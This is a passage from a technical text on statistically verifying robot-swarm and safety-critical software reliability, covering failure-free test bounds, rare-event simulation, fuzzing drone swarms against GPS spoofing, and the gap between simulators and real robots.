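Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, include that prior belief explicitly. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability is 91% for the next 100 hours, 50% for the next 1,000 and 9% for the next 10,000. For this observer to expect an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the software must already have run for a billion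 hours without failing. A well-informed observer can start from a stronger belief, but in one of their examples, a 1,000-hour test supports a median life of a million hours only for someone who already more or less believed that figure.

A clean record also loses its value as evidence if a team keeps running batches until it gets one. If p is 0.3%, a batch of 1,000 runs is clean about 5% of the time, so after 14 batches the team has a better than even chance of at least one clean batch. A team can make this mistake unintentionally by adjusting the swarm's rules after every bad batch, if the adjustments have no effect. The team should restart its count after each change, including a repair, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one.

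### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking combines these counts with the temporal logic of earlier sections. An engineer supplies a property that can be judged true or false from a finite run, such as "every drone lands within ten minutes of recall", and a model with random inputs. A program simulates a run, checks whether it satisfies the formula for that property, and records a pass or a fail. It repeats this for as many runs as a statistical rule requires.

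Hoeffding's inequality gives one rule for how many runs are needed to estimate a probability. The chance that the share of passes in n independent runs differs from the true probability by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 0.05. This gives n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs.

The number of runs needed is the same for ten robots as for 10,000, although each run takes longer with more robots. This is the method's main attraction, since exhaustively checking even ten simple robots on a small grid involves about 10²⁴ joint states.

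However, an estimate that is accurate to within one percentage point is not much use for rare failures. An estimate of 0.2% would be compatible with a true rate of 1.2%, six times as high. For rare failures, the important measure is the error relative to the rate, which depends on how many failures the runs produce. Estimating a rate to within 20% of its value takes about 96 failures. If one run in a million fails, that requires about 96 million runs.

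When a yes-or-no answer is enough, a sequential test can save many runs. Suppose engineers want to accept a swarm that fails in 1% of runs and reject one that fails in 2%, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. They keep a score that starts at 1 and measures how much better the 1% rate explains the results than the 2% rate does. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.99/0.98, and each failure halves it. They accept the swarm when the score reaches 19 and reject it when the score falls to 1/19. With no failures, they accept after 291 runs, and each failure adds about 68 to the number of clean runs needed. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 850 runs on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 1,550.

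To simulate a model, engineers must give every random choice a probability, including choices they would rather leave open, such as which robot moves first. An exhaustive check of the alpha algorithm covers every order of movement that its timing assumption allows. A simulation picks an order at random, so an order that the designers consider unlikely may hardly ever appear in the runs.

### A billion hours

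Aviation uses much stricter targets than these. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They calculate that even at this rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate the system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and a single failure is little evidence of the rate.

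A simulator can save time by running faster than reality. Butler and Finelli found that this could help for a system that receives one input a day, but not for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second. The tester also has to check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

More computing power weakens the argument about time. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than reality on each of 1,000 machines would cover 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. Detailed swarm simulation can be much slower. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports about two minutes per simulated mission with 5 to 15 drones. At that speed, 3 million missions would take 11 years on one machine, or four days on 1,000. A large computing budget could therefore support a one-in-a-million claim about such a swarm,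 provided the simulated missions are the right ones.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault they found. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In data from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

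According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Miles instead of runs

The best-known version of this arithmetic concerns test driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 US rates for human drivers as benchmarks, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For the simplest case, they applied the formula for clean runs, with each mile as one trial. Dividing three by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles without a death.

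| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

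A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances in the "Deaths" column. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

The mileages in the last row give the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the cars really are 20% safer. Without requiring that 80% chance, the figure for deaths falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would then fail half the time even if the cars were 20% safer. Smaller improvements take more testing to demonstrate, in swarms as well as in cars. If the cars were only 5% safer, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles.

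*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, which published Kalra and Paddock's report, and two car-industry groups relied on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for trials without a failure. It also has little force against the figure of 5 billion miles, because a fleet that was 20% safer would be expected to have about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only above 30 deaths. A fleet with only a few deaths would need the exact calculation.

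A more serious limitation is that the calculation treats all miles as alike and independent. A million miles on a quiet motorway provide little evidence about driving in a city centre, and after a software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles are still relevant.

### What counts as one trial

Suppose 100 drones fly 1,000 simulated missions and none of them crashes. The 100,000 flights are not independent trials, because drones on the same mission share the weather, the map and the software, and they react to one another. The results therefore do not justify claiming that a drone crashes on fewer than 0.003% of its flights, a figure that assumes 100,000 independent trials.

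Drones that share the same weather can crash together far more often than they would if their crashes were independent. Suppose one mission in 100 takes place in violent gusts, during which each drone has a separate 10% chance of crashing, and no drone ever crashes in calm air. Each drone then crashes on 0.1% of its missions on average. If crashes were independent, two particular drones would both crash on one mission in a million. They actually both crash on one mission in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because the same gusts put both at risk.

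Statisticians describe such dependence by a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 when all drones on a mission always share the same fate. In this example it is about 0.1. If each of N missions has m drones, the flights carry about as much information about the average crash rate as

mN / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent flights.

| Correlation within a mission | Independent flights that 100,000 flights are worth | 95% bound if none crashes |
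|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | About 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | About 9,200 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The formula comes from the error of an average, so the intermediate bounds are only approximate. The last row is exact, and it shows how misleading it can be to count every flight as a separate trial. Suppose a shared software fault brings down all 100 drones on one mission in 1,000. There is a 37% chance that this never happens in 1,000 missions. In that case, a tester who counted flights would claim a crash rate below 0.003%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

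Engineers cannot estimate the correlation from runs without failures, because it shows up only in how failures cluster. Unless they have some other reason to assume independence, it is safer to count missions. For a collective property such as "no two drones collide", the mission is the natural unit anyway, since each mission either satisfies the property or violates it.

Separate missions can also be statistically dependent. A thousand missions over the same simulated town sample wind and timing a thousand times, but they sample only one town. If another town's street layout would trap the swarm, repeating the same map with new random numbers will not reveal it.

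Designers can make a related error when they rely on redundancy in a group of machines. Suppose one drone fails to notice an obstacle with probability 1 in 1,000. A designer who calculates that three drones all miss it with probability one in a billion is assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for separately written versions of one program and found that feasible testing cannot justify it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

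Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, in cases where failures are common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Drones in a swarm usually run identical software, so there is even less reason to expect their errors to be independent.

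### The scenarios as sampled

The bound 3/n applies to the mix of missions that the simulator draws. If real missions come from a different mix, the bound may not apply to them, even if each run is perfectly accurate.

Suppose a swarm collides half the time when it flies through a narrow gap between buildings and never anywhere else. If one simulated mission in 10,000 includes such a gap, there is about a 95% chance that 1,000 runs will finish without a collision. A customer whose routes include a gap on one mission in three would see a collision on about one mission in six. Littlewood and Strigini point out that tests of ordinary software predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use, and that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

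Even with the right mix of scenarios, random sampling is unlikely to find very rare failures. If one mission in a million ends in a collision, a set of 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no collisions. An operator flying 1,000 missions a day would have one about every three years.

When ten robots run the alpha algorithm, about one random run in 26,000 begins in the state that leaves one robot trailing behind the rest forever, so a set of 1,000 random runs would miss it 96% of the time.

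An attacker chooses the conditions of a mission rather than sampling them at random. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, no undisturbed mission ended in a collision. For each swarm size, 100 such missions would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the collision rate without an attack. The researchers then gave one drone a false position, 5 or 10 metres from its true one, for a period chosen to do harm. In one group of 100 missions with 15 drones, they found a way to make every mission fail. The two results are compatible because the undisturbed runs only show how often collisions happen by chance. A requirement that mentions hostile interference also needs evidence of what somebody could do on purpose.

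### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for that change. Suppose a swarm collides when a gust, a lost message and a frozen position reading all occur on the same mission. Each has an independent 1% chance of occurring, so all three occur on one mission in a million.

The engineer runs the simulation with a 50% chance of each event, and one run in eight now fails. The engineer then weights each failing run by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million. Multiplying the share of failing runs by this weight gives 1/8 × 8/1,000,000, or one in a million, which matches the true failure probability. With 1,000 altered runs, the estimate typically has an error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million runs for the same accuracy.

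The engineer has to know which events to make more common, and a wrong guess can produce an estimate that looks reliable but is wrong. Suppose the swarm also collides on about one mission in 10,000 when nothing disturbs the drones, because they all reach a crossing at exactly the same moment. Only one altered run in eight is free of all three disturbances, so 1,000 runs have little more than a 1% chance of showing this collision. The estimate will usually stay near one in a million, even though the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

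Large groups make the correction harder, because the weight is a product with one factor for each random event whose probability the engineer has changed. Ten drones that may each meet a gust at any of 100 time steps give 1,000 factors. If the engineer raises the chance of each gust from 10% to 20%, a typical run has a weight below 10⁻¹⁹. The weights must average 1, so almost all the weight lies on runs too rare to be drawn in practice. Importance sampling therefore works best when a few identifiable events cause the failure.

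Splitting needs no such list of causes, but it does need a measure of how close the group is to failing. For collisions, this could be the smallest distance between any two drones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a series of shrinking distances, such as 20, 14, 10, 7, 4 and 2 metres, with the last one counting as a failure.
2. Simulate 1,000 missions and save the state of each one at the moment when two drones first come within 20 metres of each other.
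3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and save those that reach 14 metres.
4. Repeat this down to the last distance, and multiply the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

If a tenth of the runs at each of the six stages reach the next distance, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate requires only 6,000 runs, most of them partial.

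The runs in later stages may all descend from a few early ones, so they are dependent in the same way as drones on a shared mission. Repeating the whole procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies. Splitting also works badly when failures come without warning. Two robots approaching a corridor from opposite ends may look normal until both stop, so the distance between them doesn't indicate that a deadlock is near. And if every random choice is made at the start of a run, copies restarted from its midpoint will all be identical.

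### Searching for a failure

Falsification asks whether the swarm can fail, without estimating how often, so the search can concentrate on the most promising runs.

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances. At each time step, it chooses the wind, sensor errors and lost messages, and the simulator moves the group forward. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and for bringing the group close to one, and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. A failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores better than one that needs three independent 1% events, because the first is a hundred times more likely.

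The result is a likely failing run, which engineers can replay to fix the fault. The probability of that run is not the swarm's failure rate, because thousands of slightly different runs may fail in the same way, and the program may have missed other kinds of failure.

Fuzzing feeds a system many altered inputs and watches for failures. Yao and colleagues adapted it to swarms in which an attacker deceives one drone to make another crash. In one of their examples, five drones approach an obstacle and drone 5 is about to pass it on the right. The attacker falsifies drone 4's position, and drone 4 drifts to the right. The swarm's rules pull drone 5 after it to keep the formation together, and this pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle. Drone 5 hits the obstacle, and drone 4, the only drone under attack, is unharmed.

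Their first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, searches for such cases in three steps:

1. It simulates the mission without an attack and records how close each drone comes to the obstacle.
2. It builds a graph of how strongly the drones influence one another and ranks them with PageRank, a method that scores each point in a network by its connections. It then pairs the drones closest to the obstacle with the most influential others.
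3. For each pair, it adjusts the start and length of the false signal in whatever direction brings the victim closer to the obstacle, until the victim crashes or the tool has used up 20 runs.

The tool found a failure in 49% of missions with five drones and a 10-metre false shift, compared with 8% for a fuzzer that chose everything at random. Both parts of the method mattered. Guided search with randomly chosen pairs found failures in 5% of missions, and well-chosen pairs with random timing found them in 12%.

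Those results are for the Vicsek algorithm, which prioritises keeping formation over avoiding obstacles. On the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which has the opposite priority, the first tool found nothing. The researchers built a second one, SwarmFuzzBinary, which simulates every pair of drones twice, once with no attack and once with an attack lasting the whole mission. If the victim passes the obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the other, some attack of intermediate length should send it into the obstacle. The tool finds that length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Ten halvings narrow a range of 120 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

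The table gives the share of 100 missions in which each tool found at least one failure, meaning that a drone collided or stopped making progress.

| False shift | Drones | Vicsek, first tool | Vicsek, second tool | Olfati-Saber, first tool | Olfati-Saber, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 | 21% | 28% | 0% | 61% |
| 5 m | 10 | 36% | 42% | 0% | 87% |
| 5 m | 15 | 54% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
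| 10 m | 5 | 49% | 49% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 m | 10 | 59% | 65% | 0% | 99% |
| 10 m | 15 | 74% | 94% | 0% | 100% |

The second tool averaged 60.2% on the Vicsek algorithm and 86.5% on the Olfati-Saber algorithm. These percentages are not a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14. They also do not show the effect of swarm size alone, because the drones always started within the same 50-metre range, which made larger swarms more crowded. A figure of 97% means that a patient attacker with a copy of the simulator could find a successful attack for 97 missions out of 100, not that a random attack succeeds 97% of the time.

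The attacks averaged about eight seconds for the Vicsek algorithm and just over one second for the Olfati-Saber algorithm. Yao and colleagues simulated the false signals in software and left out wind and other noise, so real attacks might need to last longer or might fail.

### When a search finds nothing

SwarmFuzzGraph reports a mission as resilient if it finds no failure. For the Olfati-Saber algorithm, it would have reported all 600 missions as resilient, although a second tool found failures in 519 of the 600 it tested under the same settings. The swarm's behaviour was the same in both searches, but SwarmFuzzGraph chose poorly which drones to attack, and its guided search could skip the critical timing.

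The more reliably a tool detects real faults, the more reassuring it is when a search finds nothing. Suppose engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that a swarm has a certain kind of fault. If the tool detects such faults 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it detects them 50% of the time, the probability falls only to 33%. If it cannot detect them, the probability stays at 50%, however many runs the search took.

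The detection rate is hard to know and may differ between systems. On the Vicsek algorithm, the first tool found failures in 293 missions and the second in 361. If the two sets of missions were equally vulnerable, the first tool's detection rate was at most about 81%, since the second tool may also have missed some failures. A team that relied on this figure for the Olfati-Saber algorithm would have been badly misled.

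The second tool can also miss failures. It skips any pair of drones if the victim passes the obstacle on the same side with and without the full attack, although a shorter attack might still cause a crash. Its halving method also relies on the victim's path shifting smoothly as the attack gets longer. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming such continuity in software, where a small change of input can cause very different behaviour. These limitations do not cast doubt on the failures the tool found, because each was an actual collision or stoppage in the simulator.

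Engineers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting faults and counting how many it finds. For example, they might weaken the push that keeps drones apart or delay every tenth message. The check is useful, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones designers overlook.

The bound of 3/n does not apply to a directed search, because it requires runs drawn at random from the missions of interest, and each run in a directed search depends on the results of earlier ones. If a fuzzer finds no failures in ten thousand runs, that does not show that fewer than 0.03% of missions would fail. A team that wants both kinds of evidence needs a separate batch of random runs.

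### What coverage adds

A coverage measure records which kinds of situation the runs have included, so engineers can see what they have not tried. Most fuzzers for ordinary software use code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that have run at least once, to choose which inputs to alter further. Code coverage works less well for swarms, because a single mission past one obstacle may run every line of the avoidance code without producing a collision that depends on where five drones are at a particular moment.

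Engineers can instead divide the scenarios into categories. Ten features of a mission, such as wind, swarm size and obstacle spacing, with four levels each, give about a million combinations. There are only 720 pairs of levels from different features, and a few dozen well-chosen missions can include every pair at least once. These missions would expose any failure that a pair of levels always causes, but they could easily miss one that needs three particular levels together or one that a pair causes only occasionally.

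Describing the group's arrangement is harder. Ten drones form 45 pairs. If each pair's separation falls into one of five bands, there are up to 5⁴⁵ patterns, or about 3 × 10³¹, although many of them are geometrically impossible. No set of runs will cover more than a tiny part of them, so the engineer has to decide which differences matter, for instance by recording only the separation of the closest pair and whether the network is connected. Full coverage then depends as much on what the engineer chose to record as on how the swarm behaves.

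For random runs, the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next run will belong to a category not seen before. This is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 10,000 missions include 50 patterns that each occurred only once, about one new mission in 200 will show a pattern that the engineers have never observed. A new pattern need not be dangerous, but the earlier runs contain no example of how the swarm behaves in it.

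## When the simulator differs from the world

A bound such as 3/n describes the simulated swarm and applies to the real one only if the simulator is perfect. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explicitly assumes that the simulated dynamics exactly match those the robot meets in operation. In practice they never quite do, and roboticists call the resulting difference in behaviour the reality gap. Groups are especially prone to it because a small error in one agent changes what its neighbours sense and do next.

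### What group simulators leave out

A simple simulator delivers every message instantly. In the outdoor trial by Phillips and colleagues, one round of messages took about half a second. In that time, two drones flying towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, get 10 metres closer, and a drone that steers around a neighbour's old position may enter the path of a third. A simulator that drops messages at random can also understate the risk. Drones on a shared radio channel interfere more when many transmit close together, so losses peak in a crowd, when the messages matter most.

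Many simulators also update all agents simultaneously. The alpha algorithm kept two robots in contact when they moved simultaneously, but under the other timing assumptions, one late reaction could separate them permanently.

Drone rotors push air downwards, which affects any drone flying close below. Suppose engineers use a simulator that omits this effect to plan a vertical column of five drones spaced two metres apart. In real air, the second drone sinks a little in the wash of the first and comes closer to the third, which flies in the wash of both. Testing one drone on its own would not reveal this problem.

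Simulated robots often detect their neighbours perfectly, but real robots can miss one. Under the alpha algorithm, a robot with just enough neighbours turns round if it fails to detect one of them. If the turn takes it out of range of the others, they each lose a neighbour and may turn round too.

Contact is also hard to model. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) found in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* that simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones tended to get stuck and form clusters. The simulated robots were also identical. Small differences between the real robots' sensors and motors probably explain why some could not keep to the orderly circles seen in simulation. Both problems grew worse where robots crowded together.

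Simulators may also treat a robot as either working or dead, although many real faults disable only part of it.

### The mismatch inequality

Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world give to any set of outcomes. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. "Missions with a collision" is one such set, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d.

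Vincent and colleagues extend their guarantees to tolerate a stated amount of mismatch, d, between the simulator and the world, but the engineer has to supply d. To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 this way, the engineer must show that d is no larger than 1 in 10,000, even if the simulated swarm never fails. If the engineer can show only that d is below 1%, three million simulated runs without a failure still support only a claimed failure probability of about 1%.

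Evidence about d has to come from the real system. Suppose a team has flown 140 missions without a failure. On their own, these flights put an upper bound of about 2% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure, by which point the team would no longer need the simulator.

Comparing single manoeuvres takes less work than flying whole missions, but it can require about as many trials. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method that starts the real and simulated systems from matching states, gives both the same commands, and records the largest difference over N comparisons. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that a new comparison drawn in the same way exceeds that maximum is at most ε. For ε = 1/10,000 and 95% confidence, N is again about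 30,000. A mission with hundreds of manoeuvres would need an even smaller ε.

Large groups also have more quantities to check. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap separately for each state variable and adds up the chances that each bound is wrong. Ten drones with 12 variables each need 120 bounds, so an overall error chance of 5% leaves about 0.04% for each bound.

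The inequality covers the worst case and can be very pessimistic. Suppose the closest approach between any two drones on a mission follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, and the average is 5 metres in the simulator and 4.5 metres in reality. Anything under 2 metres counts as a failure.

| | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Average closest approach | 5 m | 4.5 m |
| Failure probability | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

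Here d is about 25%, so the inequality allows a real failure probability as high as about 25%. The true figure is only 0.09%, but the half-metre error has still made failures ten times as common as they are in the simulator.

In this example, 140 real flights would have an 88% chance of producing no failures. Their average closest approach would be accurate to about 7 centimetres, so the half-metre error would be obvious. Engineers can therefore learn much more by measuring distances than by counting failures. But to turn the measurements into a failure probability, they have to assume that the bell curve also holds at distances they have never observed.

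### Controllers that exploit their simulator

A computer can design a swarm's rules by trying many versions in simulation and keeping the best. Hasselmann and colleagues tested how well such designs transfer to real robots. They compared nine ways of evolving a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. As baselines, they included a simple random walk and Chocolate, which assembles controllers from six ready-made behaviours and six conditions for switching between them.

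Each design method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, such as gathering in a shelter or making trips between a food source and a nest. It used 200,000 simulation runs per controller. The team then tested the controllers on 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 centimetres across, in an arena of about 5 square metres.

In simulation, the neural networks clearly beat the random walk and performed about as well as Chocolate. On real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences seen between the evolutionary methods in simulation disappeared.

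The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and in the real world, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. Hasselmann and colleagues instead blame overfitting, meaning that the evolved networks relied on details of the simulator that the real world does not share. Chocolate has fewer possible controllers to choose from, so it has less opportunity to overfit. All the methods already used the standard precautions of adding noise and varying the starting positions.

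Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, gathered 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. For 43,520 pairs of these controllers, they checked whether the simulator used for the design correctly predicted which controller did better on real robots. It did so in 47% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

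They also tried a second simulation model that had not been used in the design. The table shows their median squared errors converted into percentages of real performance.

| Origin of the controller | Typical error, design model | Typical error, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural network | About 510% | 100% |
| Modular method, such as Chocolate | 32% | 30% |
| Human designer | 28% | 24% |

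The second model was no more realistic overall. When Ligot and Birattari used it to design new controllers, the evolved ones lost 86% of their simulated performance on real robots, compared with 81% for those designed on the first model. The second model had predicted better because the original controllers had not adapted to it. Ligot and Birattari produced similar drops in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* by moving controllers from one simulation model to another that was no more complex. Testers should therefore evaluate a swarm on a simulator that its designers did not use for tuning.

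The 47% figure needs careful interpretation. Most of the controllers ran only once on real robots, so luck affected which of two similar controllers performed better, and even a perfect simulator would have predicted the results for many of those pairs poorly. Each controller also appears in many pairs, so the 43,520 comparisons are not independent.

### A robot with a dead motor

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied ten e-pucks that travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense whether it has a clear view of the beacon, but not the beacon's direction. Robots with a clear view keep slightly further from their neighbours than those whose view is blocked, and this difference makes the swarm drift towards the beacon. The drift requires at least five robots. The swarm stays together because any robot that has not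 avoided anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the infrared signals of the others.

A robot that loses all power stops signalling, and the others go round it like any other obstacle. If its motors fail but it still has power, it keeps signalling, so its neighbours still treat it as a member of the swarm and turn back towards it. The failed robot then acts as an anchor.

The rest of the swarm took 387 seconds on average to leave behind one robot without power, and 879 seconds to leave behind one with dead motors. It would have taken about 328 seconds if the failed robot had not slowed the others. When two robots had dead motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs. A simulator that treats every breakdown as a total loss of power would therefore miss most of the delay that dead motors cause.

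Adding robots to this swarm makes the problem worse, even though it might seem to provide more spares. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls by the same factor. The time it needs to leave a failed robot behind is therefore proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. Further robots may fail during that time.

Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot fails once in eight hours on average and that the swarm can recover while at least 90% of its robots work. Their formula gives these results:

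| Robots | Time to leave a failed robot behind | Chance that a given robot fails in that time | Chance that at least 90% still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 3% | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6% | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 11% | 51% |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 26% | Under 0.1% |

In swarms of more than about 35 robots, more than a tenth of the robots fail on average before the swarm can get away from the first failed robot. If each robot fails once in 24 hours instead of once in eight, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

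These numbers are rough. All the trials used ten robots, the 90% limit was extrapolated from them, the formula treats every failure as a dead motor, and the eight-hour figure comes from a study of other robots. But the trials with real robots are enough to refute the common belief that a swarm is automatically robust because it has no single point of failure.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes shutting down or abandoning faulty robots as a workable answer to anchoring. That approach doesn't help a mission that needs a minimum number of robots for a long time. The paper also identifies gradual degradation as one of the most common causes of failure. If a simulator switches faults on suddenly, it leaves out the period when a robot is getting worse and its neighbours still rely on it.

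### The cloakroom at several levels of detail

The 2024 cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues compares one task across formal models, two simulators and real robots. Five robots search an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers and take them to a deposit area. No robot may enter a red zone by the fire exit, and only one at a time may enter the amber buffer around it. Besides the 1,000 runs of the simple simulator, the team ran ten trials in a detailed physics simulator and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

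The formal models, both simulators and the real trials all showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule, but they differed in how much time the robots spent in the forbidden areas.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

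The formal model built from the simple simulator had a robot in the red zone for only 14 of its 200 steps.

The detailed simulator and the laboratory could easily agree that the swarm broke the rule, because a single entry into the red zone breaks it. If the rule had allowed an average of up to 60 seconds in the zone, the swarm would have passed in the simulator and failed in the laboratory. The formal models add little independent support, because any error in the simulation data carries over into them.

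It is also unclear how much of the difference is real. Abeywickrama and colleagues report averages from only five physical trials, without giving the spread. The cameras could not always track the robots, for instance under carriers, and one gap lasted 22.8 seconds. The team used the nearest recorded position for each second, so they could have counted a robot that disappeared in the red zone as still there after it had left.

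Verification engineers noticed from the comparison that robots in the simple simulator went straight from picking up one carrier to searching for another, so the designers added the missing drop-off state.

### What AERoS adds

Engineers who use simulation results in an assurance case have to explain why differences like these are acceptable. Abeywickrama and colleagues include this task in AERoS, whose six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the design of the swarm's behaviour, its verification and its deployment. In the last stage, engineers log the differences they expect between tests and everyday use. They then test the real swarm in surroundings where they can shut down every robot in an emergency. Each stage also contributes part of the written safety argument.

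AERoS also asks for requirements about partial faults. In the cloakroom example, if half the robots each lose half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. Testing this requirement could reveal an anchoring effect that a test with only working or completely failed robots would miss.

Another requirement limits the increase in high-impact collisions from the same fault to less than 0.1%. Since the healthy swarm must have fewer than one such collision a day, the fault may add fewer than one in 1,000 days, which no practical field trial could confirm.

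AERoS organises the evidence but does not give a value for d. The team checked most of the cloakroom requirements in a simulated copy of a laboratory arena, while the intended events have 50 to 10,000 visitors. Even if the simulator matched the laboratory perfectly, the laboratory would still differ from a crowded venue. Abeywickrama and colleagues left a worked example of the full process to future work.

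### Where an imperfect simulator still helps

Engineers can distrust a simulator's failure rates and still use it to rank designs, find faults and plan field trials.

Rankings are most useful when the designs differ a lot and nobody has tuned them to the simulator. In the e-puck data, the second simulation model ranked the better controller higher in 67% of pairs from different families, such as an evolved network and a human design, but in only 46% of pairs from the same family. For human and modular designs, where the typical error was about 30%, a design that does twice as well as another in simulation is probably better, but a 10% lead is only weak evidence.

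A simulator used to find faults can be less accurate, because engineers can try to reproduce each suspected fault on real robots. A false alarm wastes one trial. But the simulator must model the cause of the fault. A simulator in which a robot's motors and signals always fail together would not have revealed the anchoring effect, however many times it was run.

A few real trials can also correct the result of a large set of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs some randomly chosen trials both in simulation and in the world, then adds the average difference, real minus simulated, to the result from the large set. Suppose a swarm succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated missions. In 50 further missions run both ways, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in reality.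 The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 80%.

The benefit depends on whether the simulator fails on the right missions:

| Evidence | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real missions alone | 80% | 5.7 points |
| With simulation, if all 5 simulated failures also fail in reality | 80% | 4.3 points |
| With simulation, if none of them does | 80% | 7.6 points |

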